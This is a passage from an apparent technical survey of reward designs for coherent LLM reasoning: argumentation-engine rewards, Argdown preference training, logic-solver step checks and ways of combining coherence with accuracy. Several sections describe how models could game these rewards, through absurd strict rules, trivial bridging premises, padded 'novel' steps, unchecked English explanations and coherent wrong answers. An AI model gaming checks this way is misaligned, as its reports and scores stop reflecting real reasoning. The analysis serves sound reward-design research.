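The fixed test set has 1,440 problems, and Deveci and colleagues ran 18 models on it at various reasoning settings. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, solving 82.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached 62.9%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 45.0% and Qwen3.5-27B 39.3%, and the smallest model solved none. The comparison leaves out Anthropic's models and OpenAI's proprietary ones, so other current models may solve more than 82.4%.

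Many failed answers were nearly right. On the status task, Qwen3.5-27B had an average F1 of 88.7 out of 100 but got every label right in only 35.8% of problems. Mistakes were more common on claims with long derivations and on undecided claims. The mistakes on undecided claims matter for coherence because unresolved conflicts leave claims undecided.

Some results are hard to interpret. On defeat diagnosis, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved every problem that used the last-link principle for comparing arguments, but only 15% of those that used weakest-link. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker model overall, solved 28.3% of the last-link problems and 73.3% of the weakest-link ones. One possible explanation is that the reference answers follow a convention about what a full diagnosis includes, and some models interpret it differently. The reported comparison with Arg2P covered the statuses of claims, so it doesn't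 rule this out. An engine can apply the definitions correctly and still mark a reasonable answer wrong if the task specifies the answer badly.

### Training on the engine's marks

Deveci and colleagues then used these marks as rewards to train Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. They used GRPO, with 16 answers to each problem, and generated new problems from the first twelve levels. A fully correct answer earned 1. Most other answers earned 0, but on four of the analysis tasks a partly correct answer could earn a little:

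$$r = 0.3 \cdot \max\left(0, \frac{s - b}{1 - b}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the answer's partial score and $b$ is the best score available from a fixed guess. If the best fixed guess scores 0.4, an answer that scores 0.9 earns 0.25. Answers longer than 40,960 tokens earned nothing. The training program favored types of problem that the model solved about half the time, so that the answers in a group would rarely all get the same reward.

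After 200 training steps, the model solved 53.3% of 1,440 held-out problems, compared with 20.4% before. Success on construction tasks rose from 24.4% to 80.0%, but success on analysis tasks only rose from 16.4% to 26.6%:

| Task | Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | construction | 15.0% | 89.7% |
| Defence | construction | 21.7% | 89.4% |
| Attack and defence | construction | 25.8% | 92.5% |
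| Counter-argument | construction | 20.0% | 83.6% |
| Counter-argument, strict rules allowed | construction | 24.2% | 79.2% |
| Preferences | construction | 40.0% | 45.8% |
| Status | analysis | 13.3% | 33.9% |
| Formalization | analysis | 7.5% | 23.1% |
| Perturbation | analysis | 1.7% | 13.1% |
| Defeat diagnosis | analysis | 15.8% | 24.4% |
| Semantics | analysis | 12.5% | 17.8% |
| Claim chain | analysis | 47.5% | 47.2% |

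The model also improved on kinds of problems that were not in its training, which suggests it did not simply memorize. Success rose from 6.2% to 38.4% on levels 13 to 15, which are higher than any level in training, and from 15.5% to 45.2% on combinations of task and level that the training had skipped. Part of the gain came from finishing more answers, since the original model ran out of space on 12.8% of construction problems and the trained model on only 0.4%. But even if all these unfinished answers were counted as correct, the construction gain would be 43.2 percentage points, compared with the measured 55.6.

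The difference between construction and analysis may come from the number of acceptable answers. An analysis problem usually has one right answer, which depends on tracking every relevant attack. A construction problem can have many solutions, so a few general tricks may go a long way. Suppose the theory for the train example accepts that the 9:40 arrives in time, and the task is to get the opposite claim accepted. If strict rules are allowed, one line is enough:

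$$\text{BoardClear} \rightarrow \neg \text{InTime}$$

Under this rule, if the live board shows no delay, the train will certainly be late. The rule is absurd, but the engine accepts the solution because no argument can rebut the conclusion of a strict rule. In ArgGYM the claims have no meaning, so no rule is more plausible than any other. In ordinary language, the same move would mean inventing a convenient premise to win an argument. Deveci and colleagues don't report whether the trained model relies on tricks like this, but that would be worth checking before using construction tasks to teach careful reasoning.

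The analysis tasks that gave partial credit improved by 14 points on average, and the other two by about 2.5. This suggests that partial credit helps, though the tasks also differ in other ways. The claim-chain task didn't improve on the held-out test set, but it rose from 39.2% to 49.2% on the original one.

In the preference task, 2,325 of 2,512 sampled answers earned the reward under last-link, but only 1 of 2,480 did under weakest-link. With almost no successes to learn from, the trained model still solved none of the weakest-link problems in testing.

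### What carried over to other benchmarks

Deveci and colleagues also tested the model on thirteen other benchmarks. Scores on GSM8K, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, which cover mathematics and general knowledge, changed by at most 0.6 points. The other ten gave these results:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoardgameQA | contradictory information with stated priorities | 92.8 | 93.9 |
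| LogicNMR | explicit default rules and updates | 94.1 | 95.5 |
| δ-NLI | whether new evidence strengthens or weakens a conclusion | 82.4 | 84.4 |
| DEFREASING | general properties with exceptions | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| Belief-R | revising a conclusion after new evidence | 49.9 | 49.6 |
| LogicBench | several kinds of logic | 84.4 | 84.2 |
| Multi-LogiEval | logic problems with several steps | 75.6 | 74.8 |
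| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 74.4 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 73.2 | 78.5 |
| BBEH | a mixture of hard reasoning tasks | 48.3 | 50.9 |

The three largest gains are on GPQA Diamond, LiveCodeBench and BBEH, which have little to do with argumentation. These benchmarks have the longest answers, and the trained model ran out of space less often. On GPQA Diamond, for example, the share of unfinished answers fell from 6.6% to 1.5%. Among answers that both versions finished, the gains shrink to 1.9 points on GPQA Diamond, 2.1 on LiveCodeBench and 1.1 on BBEH, and only the LiveCodeBench gain is clearly different from zero. Part of the improvement therefore comes from finishing more answers, which is useful but isn't evidence of better argumentation.

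Like ArgGYM, BoardgameQA and LogicNMR spell out rules and exceptions. Gains on both are small, partly because the original model already scored above 92. In BoardgameQA's main subsets, accuracy rose by 4.4 points on problems with three reasoning steps and fell by 1.2 on those with one. One would expect this pattern if the training helped the model follow long chains of rules.

The Belief-R result is the most disappointing for anyone hoping to teach coherence. The Belief-R score averages two accuracies, one for keeping a conclusion when new evidence doesn't affect it and one for revising the conclusion when it does. The original model kept its conclusion in 97.3% of the cases where it should have, but revised it in only 2.4% of the cases that called for a change. After training, these figures were 97.5% and 1.6%. Withdrawing a conclusion after a good objection is central to defeasible reasoning.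 The perturbation task trains something very similar on formal theories, but the trained model still almost never did it in ordinary language.

On LogicBench's 440 yes/no questions about non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn a conclusion, accuracy fell from 77.0% to 75.1%. The largest drops were 6.7 points on one type of reasoning about exceptions and 6.3 on reasoning about priorities. These subsets have only 40 and 80 questions, so the exact figures are unreliable. But accuracy also fell at all five depths of Multi-LogiEval's non-monotonic questions, by about 2.5 points overall. The model may have learned to handle exceptions only when a problem states them as formal rules.

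All these results come from one training run. Deveci and colleagues evaluated the finished model three times and got between 52.2% and 54.0% on the held-out problems, but that range shows only how much one model's answers vary. The 32.9-point gain on ArgGYM is far too large to be noise, but changes of one or two points on other benchmarks could easily differ in a second run. Deveci and colleagues also didn't train a comparison model on unrelated puzzles, so even the real gains may not depend on argumentation.

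### Argunauts: analyses that have to agree

Most ArgGYM problems come with a finished theory. Betz (2025), in *Argunauts Training Phase III*, instead trained a model to analyze real argumentative texts. Such texts have no answer key, so the reward depends on whether an analysis is well formed and whether different analyses of the same text agree.

The model writes its analyses in Argdown, a plain-text notation for arguments. The train example looks like this:

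```
[Train]: Take the 9:40 train.
  <+ <Board>: The live board shows no delay.
  <- <Works>: Engineering works delay the line.
    <- <Ended>: The works ended yesterday.
```

The symbol `<+` marks a support and `<-` an attack, and the indentation shows which claim each one applies to.

In the four basic tasks, the model marks the claims in a text, draws an argument map, rewrites an argument as a list of premises and a conclusion, or writes such a list with logical formulas attached. Six compound tasks combine these. For example, the model may have to mark up a text and map it, so that every marked claim matches a node in the map and the supports and attacks are the same in both. In four more tasks, the model starts from an earlier analysis. The fourteen tasks are covered by about 40 pass/fail checks, including checks for valid syntax, valid inferences and agreement between analyses.

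These checks are useful, but a model can pass them with a poor analysis. If it finds only one claim and one supporting reason in a long text, its markup and map can still agree perfectly. Betz also uses about 40 softer scores, for qualities such as staying close to the text and including many links, which may discourage this. The validity check is also easy to pass, because any argument becomes valid with an extra premise saying that if the other premises are true, so is the conclusion. One of Betz's sample solutions uses such a premise. In the painting example, the model could add "If the room faces north and the frame is gilt, the painting should be moved," which at least lets a reader see the weak step.

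Betz started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that already had some training in argument analysis, and trained it further with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another. Each failed check produced a specific error message, which Betz used to build extra pairs of answers. Suppose one map is correct and another is missing a label. The first pair teaches the model to prefer the correct map. In the extra pair, the prompt tells the model to leave out a label, so the faulty map becomes the preferred answer. Betz intended this to teach the model exactly what was wrong with the faulty map.

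The method can also learn when every answer fails. If one wrong answer avoids a certain mistake and another doesn't, adding an instruction to avoid that mistake to the prompt makes the first answer the preferred one. This might have helped with ArgGYM's weakest-link preference problems, where GRPO had almost no successes to learn from. When all its first attempts fail, the Argunauts model also writes feedback based on the error messages and revises its answers. Betz then builds more preference pairs by comparing the revisions with the originals and the more helpful feedback with the less helpful.

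The curriculum adapts to the model's progress. Betz reserves a tenth of the exercises for the basic tasks and distributes the rest from the hardest task downwards. Each task keeps a share of its exercises equal to the model's success rate on its weakest prerequisite. The remainder goes to the prerequisites, mostly to those with the lowest success rates. For example, if the model succeeds at 90% of maps and 60% of markups, the task that combines them keeps 60% of its exercises, while markup gets 32% and mapping 8%.

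Over 128 rounds of training, the model learned several skills that it had lacked completely. Around round 4, it began to succeed at rewriting arguments as premises and conclusions, and around round 20, at adding logical formulas. Around round 40, it began to produce markups and maps that agreed with each other, though less reliably. It never learned to combine markup with a logical reconstruction. Its scores on skills it had learned dropped when training moved to other tasks, then recovered when training returned to those skills.

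The improvement did not carry over well to conversation. Betz gave the model a text arguing that school uniforms reduce crime and asked for an Argdown map, but the model replied that the text contained no argument. Later it supported the claim that uniforms deter crime with three premises about bullying and belonging, and left out the text's crime statistics. Betz concluded that better scores on the tasks don't directly lead to better chats, and that the model will probably need a final stage of ordinary instruction training. This was a single chat with a development version, and Betz hadn't yet run standard benchmarks. Still, mapping a text was one of the basic training tasks, so the model failed at something it had practiced when little more than the setting had changed.

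### From formal answers to free-form traces

None of these projects measured whether the trained model's own free-form reasoning became more coherent. Deveci and colleagues scored answers, and Betz scored analyses of other people's texts. Li and colleagues trained their models on written steps, but those steps follow a fixed algorithm that ordinary questions don't have.

The fall in unfinished answers suggests that ArgGYM training shortened at least the longest traces. The shorter traces may contain fewer dead ends, or the model may have stopped making useful checks. A direct test would give the original and trained models questions with conflicting source documents. Annotators who didn't know which model wrote each trace could then count its unresolved conflicts and unanswered objections. The Belief-R result gives little reason to expect the trained model to be much better at revising its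 conclusions.

These tasks may be more useful for training the model that extracts argument graphs from traces. ArgGYM's formalization task is a simplified version of that job, and Gemini 3.8 Flash already solves 99.2% of it. However, the task's English descriptions come from templates that state every rule and preference, which real traces rarely do. Argunauts is closer to what an extractor needs because its texts are real. Its checks could reject a graph with broken syntax or with links that don't match the markup, but they wouldn't catch an objection that the model left out of both the markup and the graph.

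## Checking each step with a logic solver

ArgGYM's engine checks answers to argumentation problems. A logic solver can also check the steps of the model's own reasoning, if each step must follow deductively from the premises and earlier steps. In ASPIC+ terms, the trace may then use only strict rules. The solver checks only whether each step follows, so nobody has to judge whether a reason is good enough.

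### How the check works

Suppose a question gives two premises, that everyone with a pass may enter the archive and that Dana has a pass. The model writes, "Dana may enter the archive." The first job is to translate all three sentences into logic:

$$\forall x\,(\text{Pass}(x) \rightarrow \text{Enter}(x)), \qquad \text{Pass}(\text{Dana}), \qquad \text{Enter}(\text{Dana})$$

An SMT solver, a program such as Z3 that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together, then tests whether the premises could hold while the step is false. If $\Gamma$ stands for the premises and earlier accepted steps and $z$ for the new step, the step follows when

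$$\Gamma \cup \{\neg z\} \text{ is unsatisfiable.}$$

Here no situation makes both premises true and "Dana may enter" false, so the step passes. The alternative is a proof checker such as Lean, which requires the model to write a complete formal proof and then checks that each line is correct.

A second test checks whether $\Gamma \cup \{z\}$ is satisfiable. If it isn't, the step contradicts something already accepted. The test also fails whenever the formulas in $\Gamma$ contradict one another, a case in which every possible step would pass the first test.

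The last job is to turn the verdicts into a reward. Five projects from 2026 differ in how they do this and in who translates the sentences.

### PRoSFI: full marks only if every step passes

Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, used the simplest reward. In their method, PRoSFI, the model first reasons freely and then writes a structured summary. Each step in the summary has an identifier, a formal conclusion, the name of a logical rule and a list of at most four premises or earlier steps that it depends on. The question supplies its premises already translated into logic. A prover checks each step, and the response earns

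- 1.0 if the answer is correct and every step passes,
- 0.3 if the answer is correct but some step fails,
- 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is right,
- 0 otherwise.

The model doesn't have to write full proofs. When Chen and colleagues asked for complete Lean proofs instead, only 13.8% of responses to hard problems earned the full reward.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 769 problems from ProverQA, a set of computer-generated logic puzzles about, for example, whether Hattie gains community respect. They rewarded a second model only for the answer and the format. "Soundness" in the table is the share of responses with both a correct answer and valid reasoning.

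| Training reward | Accuracy, Hard | Soundness, Hard | Accuracy, Extra | Soundness, Extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Every step checked | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

Before training, the model had 46.0% accuracy and 9.0% soundness on the Hard problems. Answer-only training therefore doubled accuracy but left most of the reasoning invalid. Results were similar on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth. With eight people, one more than in training, soundness was 47.9% after answer-only training and 80.9% after PRoSFI.

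The soundness figures come from a judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, rather than the prover. This is sensible, because the prover never receives the free reasoning before the summary. But Chen and colleagues checked only 20 of the judge's verdicts by hand. The judge was right about all ten responses from the answer-only model. On the ten from PRoSFI it was slightly too strict, faulting two for minor slips such as a wrongly named rule. A judge that made serious errors 10% of the time would still make none in 20 checks about one time in eight. PRoSFI's numbered, rule-by-rule style may also be easier for the judge to follow. Neither problem could easily explain a 54-point gap, but they make the exact figures less certain.

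A more serious gap is that no model was trained to write PRoSFI's structured steps with rewards based only on its answers. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the format, which makes the model list what each step depends on.

### Valid, trivial, novel and contradictory steps

PRoSFI gives full marks to a correct proof padded with ten restatements of a premise, since each restatement follows. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, designed a reward called SPRING to prevent this. It separates the *domain constraints*, which are the general rules of a puzzle, from the clues. The solver then classifies each formal step:

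- A step is *valid* if the constraints and clues together imply it and are consistent with it.
- A step is *tautological* if the constraints imply it without any clues.
- A valid step is *novel* if it is not tautological, does not restate a clue, and does not already follow from the constraints and the earlier accepted steps.
- A step is *contradictory* if it cannot be true together with the constraints, the clues and the earlier accepted steps.

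Here is an invented puzzle. A landscape, a portrait and a still life hang in rooms 1 to 3, one in each room, with the rooms numbered from left to right. The clues are that the landscape is immediately to the left of the portrait, and that the portrait is not in room 2. A model writes:

> 1. The portrait is in room 1, 2 or 3.
> 2. The portrait is in room 3.
> 3. The still life is in room 3.

| Step | Do the constraints alone imply it? | Do the constraints and clues imply it? | Do the constraints and earlier steps imply it? | Verdict |
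|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | valid but tautological |
| 2 | no | yes | no | valid and novel |
| 3 | no | no | no | contradictory |

Step 1 would be true whatever the clues were. Step 2 needs both clues, since the first leaves only rooms 2 and 3 for the portrait and the second excludes room 2. Step 3 puts a second painting in room 3, which contradicts step 2. A third step of "The portrait is not in room 1" would have been valid but not novel, because it already follows from step 2.

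The reward combines these verdicts with the accuracy of the answer:

$$R = 0.15\,r_{\text{parsed}} + 0.10\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.60\,r_{\text{acc}} + (0.5 + 0.5\,r_{\text{acc}})\,(0.40\,r_{\text{novel}} + 0.30\,r_{\text{cons}} - 0.15\,r_{\text{contra}})$$

The first two terms reward readable output, and $r_{\text{cons}}$ rewards steps compatible with the final answer. If each term lies between 0 and 1, a readable response with a wrong answer can earn at most 0.60, while one with a correct answer earns at least 0.70. Good steps therefore can't make up for a wrong answer.

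On ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, SPRING solved more puzzles than answer-only training with all four models tested:

| Model | Best answer-only training | SPRING without the novelty term | SPRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6% | 19.3% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 67.3% | 61.4% | 73.7% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 49.0% | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.9% | 69.4% | 77.9% |

SPRING's figures are averages over three runs, with standard deviations of about a point or less, so they are better evidence than results from a single run. SPRING also beat answer-only training on law-school admission questions and on Knights and Knaves.

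The middle column shows results without the novelty term. This reward still favours consistency and penalizes contradictions, but three of the four models did worse with it than with answer-only training. The traces of Qwen3-4B-Thinking also became less coherent. When it failed a puzzle, it wrote 6.77 contradictions per 100 steps, compared with 0.46 under the full reward and 2.52 when Ali and colleagues removed both the novelty term and the contradiction penalty. They suggest that a penalty alone discourages bad steps without guiding the model towards useful ones. The contradiction counts come from one model on one benchmark, but they suggest that rewarding only the absence of conflict can make reasoning less coherent.

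The definition of novelty still allows padding. A step that joins the two clues with "and" counts as novel, because it isn't equivalent to either clue and no earlier step implies it. A model can also split one deduction into two by writing "The portrait is not in room 1" before "The portrait is in room 3", since both are novel in that order. But SPRING's successful traces were shorter than those without the novelty term (22 steps against 35), so there is no sign that the model learned to pad.

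Performance fell sharply with puzzle size. Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 91.5% of the small puzzles after training but only 20.4% of the extra-large ones.

### PROOF-R1: credit for the steps the answer needs

A step can be novel but irrelevant to the answer. PROOF-R1, which Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, therefore traces the declared dependencies backwards from the final answer. Only the steps on that chain are rewarded or penalized for the outcome.

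Every step also gets its own score. It earns 0 if it is malformed, 0.1 if it doesn't follow, 0.3 if it follows but misapplies its named rule or repeats something, and 1 if it passes every check. Later steps can't rely on a conclusion that fails. In one problem, Jayceon either has raw talent or is dedicated, but not both, and he has no raw talent. The untrained model concluded that he is not dedicated. The solver rejected this, so the next step, which relied on it, failed too. The trained model correctly concluded that he is dedicated and based its answer on that.

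With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of steps that followed from their dependencies rose only from 67.6% to 70.2%, but the share that also applied their named rule correctly rose from 18.9% to 41.2%. The stronger Qwen3-8B reached 96.6% and 94.4% on the same measures. Most of the improvement carried over to FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by people. The share of steps that followed from their dependencies rose from 64.5% to 82.6% on FOLIO, but the number of correct answers rose by only three out of 153.

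Zhang and colleagues also reimplemented PRoSFI and compared it with an answer-only model that wrote the same structured steps, which is close to the missing control. With Qwen2.5-7B, 62.6% of steps followed from their dependencies after PRoSFI training, compared with 68.1% after answer-only training. With Qwen3-8B, PRoSFI was slightly ahead, at 95.1% against 94.2%. This suggests that the format may account for a good part of the improvement Chen and colleagues measured.

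It is not a clean replication, however. Chen and colleagues measured whole responses and left out problems whose correct answer is "uncertain", whereas Zhang and colleagues measured single steps and kept those problems. The problems also seem to differ greatly in difficulty. With the same base model, accuracy was 44.9% on PROOF-R1's hard problems and 93.0% in the PRoSFI experiment.

The choice of solver did not affect the pass rates, which were the same when Zhang and colleagues repeated their checks with cvc5, veriT and Isabelle. The checks also added little training time. Training took 2.73 hours per 100 steps, compared with 2.64 for ordinary GRPO.

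### VeriLogic: proofs for and against

*VeriLogic* has the model argue three cases for every question: that the statement is true, that it is false, and that the premises don't settle it. The first two cases include a Lean proof. Each case receives its own reward for its verdict, proof and consistency with the final answer, and that reward affects only that case's text. When Lean rejects a proof at test time, the model receives the error message and can try to repair the proof up to three times.

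With Qwen3-8B, the complete system averaged 96.5% on six logic benchmarks. Separate experiments with parts of the system help to explain where the gain came from:

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, questions in English | 80.7% |
| Original model, questions also formalized in Lean | 90.0% |
| GRPO with random rewards | 91.9% |
| GRPO with rewards for the answer and format | 92.7% |
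| GRPO with separate rewards for each case | 93.7% |
| Separate rewards and repairs at test time | 96.5% |

The random-reward run, a kind of control that the TRACE experiment lacked, scored within 0.8 points of the run with real answer rewards. Separate rewards added about one more point. On 1,700 test questions, each difference is roughly one standard error, so either could be due to chance. Translating the questions and repairing proofs clearly helped more than the choice of reward.

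Accuracy seems to depend on which part of the response is rewarded. When the rewards for each case applied to the whole response instead, accuracy fell to 90.8%, below plain GRPO. Swapping the rewards for the "true" and "false" cases lowered it to 72.8%. A designer with a verdict on a particular step should therefore probably apply it to the text of that step.

The test set favours this method. It contains only questions that Lean could process, and questions with a true or false answer also needed a proof that Lean accepted. Results on an unfiltered set would probably be lower.

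### LogicTrack: checking while the model writes

The solver can also guide a model without training it. In Hu, Yang and colleagues' *LogicTrack* (2026), the model stops after each step, and a formalization model translates that step for the solver. Each step has to include the premises it uses, any background knowledge it takes for granted, such as "a father is a parent", and its conclusion. The score is

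$$\text{SBR} = \lambda R_{\text{fidelity}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{verify}}$$

The first term is 1 if the assumptions come from the question or are acceptable common sense, and don't conflict with one another. The second is 1 if the conclusion follows, 0 if the solver refutes it or can't read the translation, and a value in between if the solver can't decide. If a step's score or the running average is too low, the model gets a short description of the error and rewrites the step.

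Hu and colleagues tested seven models on eight benchmarks. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, and a stricter measure that counts only answers with fully verified steps rose from 21.5% to 46.6%. Part of the second gain comes from the method's design, since the search rewrites steps until the same kind of check accepts them.

A model can have more of its steps verified by the solver and still become less accurate. On LogiQA, a set of exam questions, the share of GPT-4o-mini's steps that were unverified fell from 46% to 16%, but its accuracy also fell, from 61.9% to 54.5%. Five of the other six models improved on LogiQA, so this is not a general effect.

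### What the solver never sees

A solver checks formulas, not the English sentences that people read. In SPRING, each formal step comes with an English explanation that nothing checks. The model could write, "The portrait is in room 3 because visitors like it there," next to the formula for "portrait in room 3", and the step would pass. PRoSFI and PROOF-R1 don't check the free reasoning before the summary, and *VeriLogic* doesn't check most of its English sentences. These methods reward the formal steps that accompany the English, so any improvement in the coherence of the English is a side effect. The judge's ratings of PRoSFI suggest that this side effect exists.

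LogicTrack translates the English steps directly, but this shifts the risk of error to the translator. The model that judges whether background knowledge is acceptable also strongly affects the result, because if it accepts too much, an unsupported recommendation can become a valid deduction.

Translating the premises is risky for the same reason. PROOF-R1 includes a proof that verified steps guarantee the answer, provided the formal premises are consistent and mean the same as the English ones. The ProverQA experiments supply formal premises, which most real questions don't have. In SPRING, the model translates the clues itself, and the solver checks that they have a solution and lead to a single answer. A mistranslated clue can pass that test, and the solver then checks the steps against the wrong puzzle. With *VeriLogic*, Lean accepted 58.0% of translations at first and 99.6% after repairs,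 but it checks only whether the formulas are well formed, not whether they are faithful.

Even some deductive reasoning is hard to check this way. People often solve Knights and Knaves by supposing that someone is a knight and showing that this leads to a contradiction. If the model writes the supposition as a plain claim, SPRING's definitions make it a contradictory step, so the model has to write a conditional instead, such as "If A is a knight, then B is a knave." PROOF-R1's training rules provide no way to make a temporary assumption and then withdraw it. It is also hard to show with a chain of deductions that the premises don't settle whether a statement is true, because failing to prove it true or false doesn't show that no proof exists. *VeriLogic* offers no proof check for that case.

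### Where deduction is the wrong standard

When the premises are explicit and the conclusion should follow from them, a solver is a much stronger check than an argument graph. A solver would reject the step from "the frame is gilt" to "the painting should be moved", which the grounded extension accepts. A solver can also find a contradiction that arises only when several statements are combined, even if the extractor has not marked an attack between them.

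Most everyday reasoning doesn't meet this standard and doesn't need to. In one example from Chen and colleagues, Alvaro faces adversity and either stays motivated or pursues goals, and the answer-only model wrongly concluded that he overcame the challenge. That is a mistake in a logic puzzle, but elsewhere it might be a reasonable guess that further evidence could overturn.

Developers can't fix this by turning every generalization into a premise either. Suppose the premises include "The clinic is open on every weekday" and "Today is Tuesday". The solver confirms that the clinic is open. If the model then adds the premise that a burst pipe has closed the clinic today, the solver reports a contradiction. It can't treat today as an exception, which would be the sensible response, because in classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. A reward that penalizes contradictions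 would therefore penalize the model for mentioning the pipe. Developers could add "unless something unusual has happened" to the rule, but then the model would have to prove that nothing unusual has happened before it could conclude that the clinic is open.

Weighing reasons is no easier to check. Damp is a reason to move the painting and the risk of damage in transit is a reason to leave it, but neither implies a decision. The model could add the premise "The damp matters more than the risk," and the recommendation would follow. The solver would then confirm that inference without checking the difficult judgement, which is whether the damp does matter more.

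A designer could combine the two approaches by checking the strict links in an argument graph with a solver and using the grounded extension for the defeasible ones. The extractor would still have to decide which links are strict.

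## Combining coherence with correctness in one reward

A developer who wants both coherent reasoning and correct answers has to combine a coherence score with an accuracy score, whether the coherence score comes from a grounded extension, a classifier or a solver. Some formulas for combining them reward well-argued wrong answers, and GRPO can make that reward much stronger than its weight in the formula.

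### Sums, gates and power means

Let $a$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $c$ be the coherence score, from 0 to 1, and let $w$ be the weight on coherence. A *weighted sum* adds the scores:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = (1-w)\,a + w\,c$$

A *gate* counts coherence only when the answer is right:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = a\,\big((1-w) + w\,c\big)$$

A *power mean* has an exponent $p$ that controls how far a high score can make up for a low one:

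$$R_{\text{power}} = \big((1-w)\,a^p + w\,c^p\big)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$, the power mean is the weighted sum. As $p$ falls, the smaller score matters more. At $p = 0$, the formula becomes the geometric mean $a^{1-w}c^{w}$, which is 0 if either score is 0.

The table shows the rewards for $w = 0.3$ and $p = 0.2$:

| Trace | $a$ | $c$ | Sum | Gate | Power mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent, right answer | 1 | 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
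| Incoherent, right answer | 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Coherent, wrong answer | 0 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Incoherent, wrong answer | 0 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.0005 |

The argument that puts an embassy in Sydney is coherent but reaches a wrong answer. It scores 0.27 under the weighted sum, 0 under the gate, and almost 0 under the power mean. The power mean also penalizes incoherence in a right answer more than the other two do. All three formulas rank right answers above wrong ones here, but the weighted sum can reverse that order if $w$ is above 0.5.

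### How GRPO changes the weights

GRPO measures each reward against the group's mean and standard deviation, which can undo the differences between the formulas.

Suppose a model gives four wrong answers to a question, with coherence scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is about 0.148, so under a weighted sum the advantages are

$$-1.18, \quad -0.51, \quad +0.17, \quad +1.52$$

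The weight $w$ multiplies both each reward's difference from the mean and the standard deviation, so it cancels. Giving accuracy more weight doesn't change the advantages either, because the accuracy term is 0 for all four answers. The most coherent wrong answer gets an advantage of +1.52, almost as much as the +1.73 that a single right answer among four would get from an answer-only reward.

The power mean with $p = 0.2$ has the same problem. It shrinks the four rewards to between 0.001 and 0.002, but in proportion, so dividing by the standard deviation restores the same advantages. All four rewards are exactly 0 only when $p$ is 0 or below, and the model then learns nothing from the group. A gate has the same effect.

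If all four answers are right, the accuracy term is again equal for all of them. The sum and the gate both give the advantages above, and the power mean gives similar ones. A gate therefore removes the pressure towards coherent wrong answers, but coherence alone still determines the advantages when every answer is right. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, consider this a benefit because the model can keep learning from questions it already answers correctly. It is a benefit if the score measures better reasoning, but with a score like TRACE, the model would learn to leave out objections.

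In mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers, correctness matters more than coherence. If the answers with coherence 0.5 and 0.9 were right and the other two wrong, a sum with $w = 0.3$ would give the right ones +0.83 and +1.16 and the wrong ones −1.03 and −0.95. How often a group is mixed depends on the question's difficulty. A model that is right one time in ten will get all eight answers in a group wrong 43% of the time, so a weighted sum does the most damage on hard questions.

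One possible fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does. The most coherent wrong answer would then get an advantage of about 0.07 with $w = 0.3$ and 0.02 with $w = 0.1$. But *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tried this while training a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the output format. Over five runs, the trained models produced the right format 0% of the time, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO.

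Their own method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately within the group, then adds the weighted results and rescales them across the whole batch. In the tool-calling experiment, it raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and format compliance from 76.3% to 80.7%. With a coherence reward, GDPO would make the coherence weight matter even in groups where every answer is wrong, but it would also give coherence more influence in mixed groups. In the mixed example above, equal weights would give the right answer with coherence 0.5 an advantage of −0.18 before rescaling. Training would then make a right answer less likely, which would be especially harmful if the low coherence score came from an extraction error.

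### Tests of gating

Several experiments favor gating one reward on the other over adding the two. The clearest comparison is also by Liu and colleagues, although their second reward was for keeping responses under 4,000 tokens, not for coherence. Brevity is much easier to learn than competition mathematics, and the models learned it first, losing accuracy as they did. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how many AIME answers ran over the limit. Giving the length reward only for right answers worked better. With a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised AIME accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% under GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% under GDPO. Only the 57.7% result beat the model's accuracy before training, 55.4%. A coherence reward is likely to reduce accuracy in the same way whenever a model can raise its coherence score more easily than it can find right answers.

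Fan and colleagues used a reward closer to coherence. They had a language model improve reasoning traces for programming problems or damage them with flaws such as factual errors and logical gaps. They then trained a reward model to prefer the better versions. When they added the reward model's score to the reward for working code, the score rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 steps while the quality of the code stagnated. With a gate, the score rose slowly and the code kept improving. Average performance on coding benchmarks was 50.4% before training, 54.9% after answer-only training and 58.5% with the gated reward. On pairs of good and flawed traces that Fan and colleagues had checked by hand, the reward model picked the better one only 62.6% of the time. A gate may therefore make a weak score useful, at least for programs that tests can check.

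*H²R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) compared three ways of combining correctness and reasoning quality in one reward for mathematical proofs. A judge model with access to a reference solution decided whether each proof was right and rated its reasoning from 1 to 5. The model trained with a gate, which gave no reward for wrong proofs, solved 45.65% of test problems. A softer gate that allowed some reward for wrong proofs gave 41.30%, and simply adding the two scores gave 39.13%. Without a gate, 34.2% of wrong proofs had a reasoning score of at least 3.

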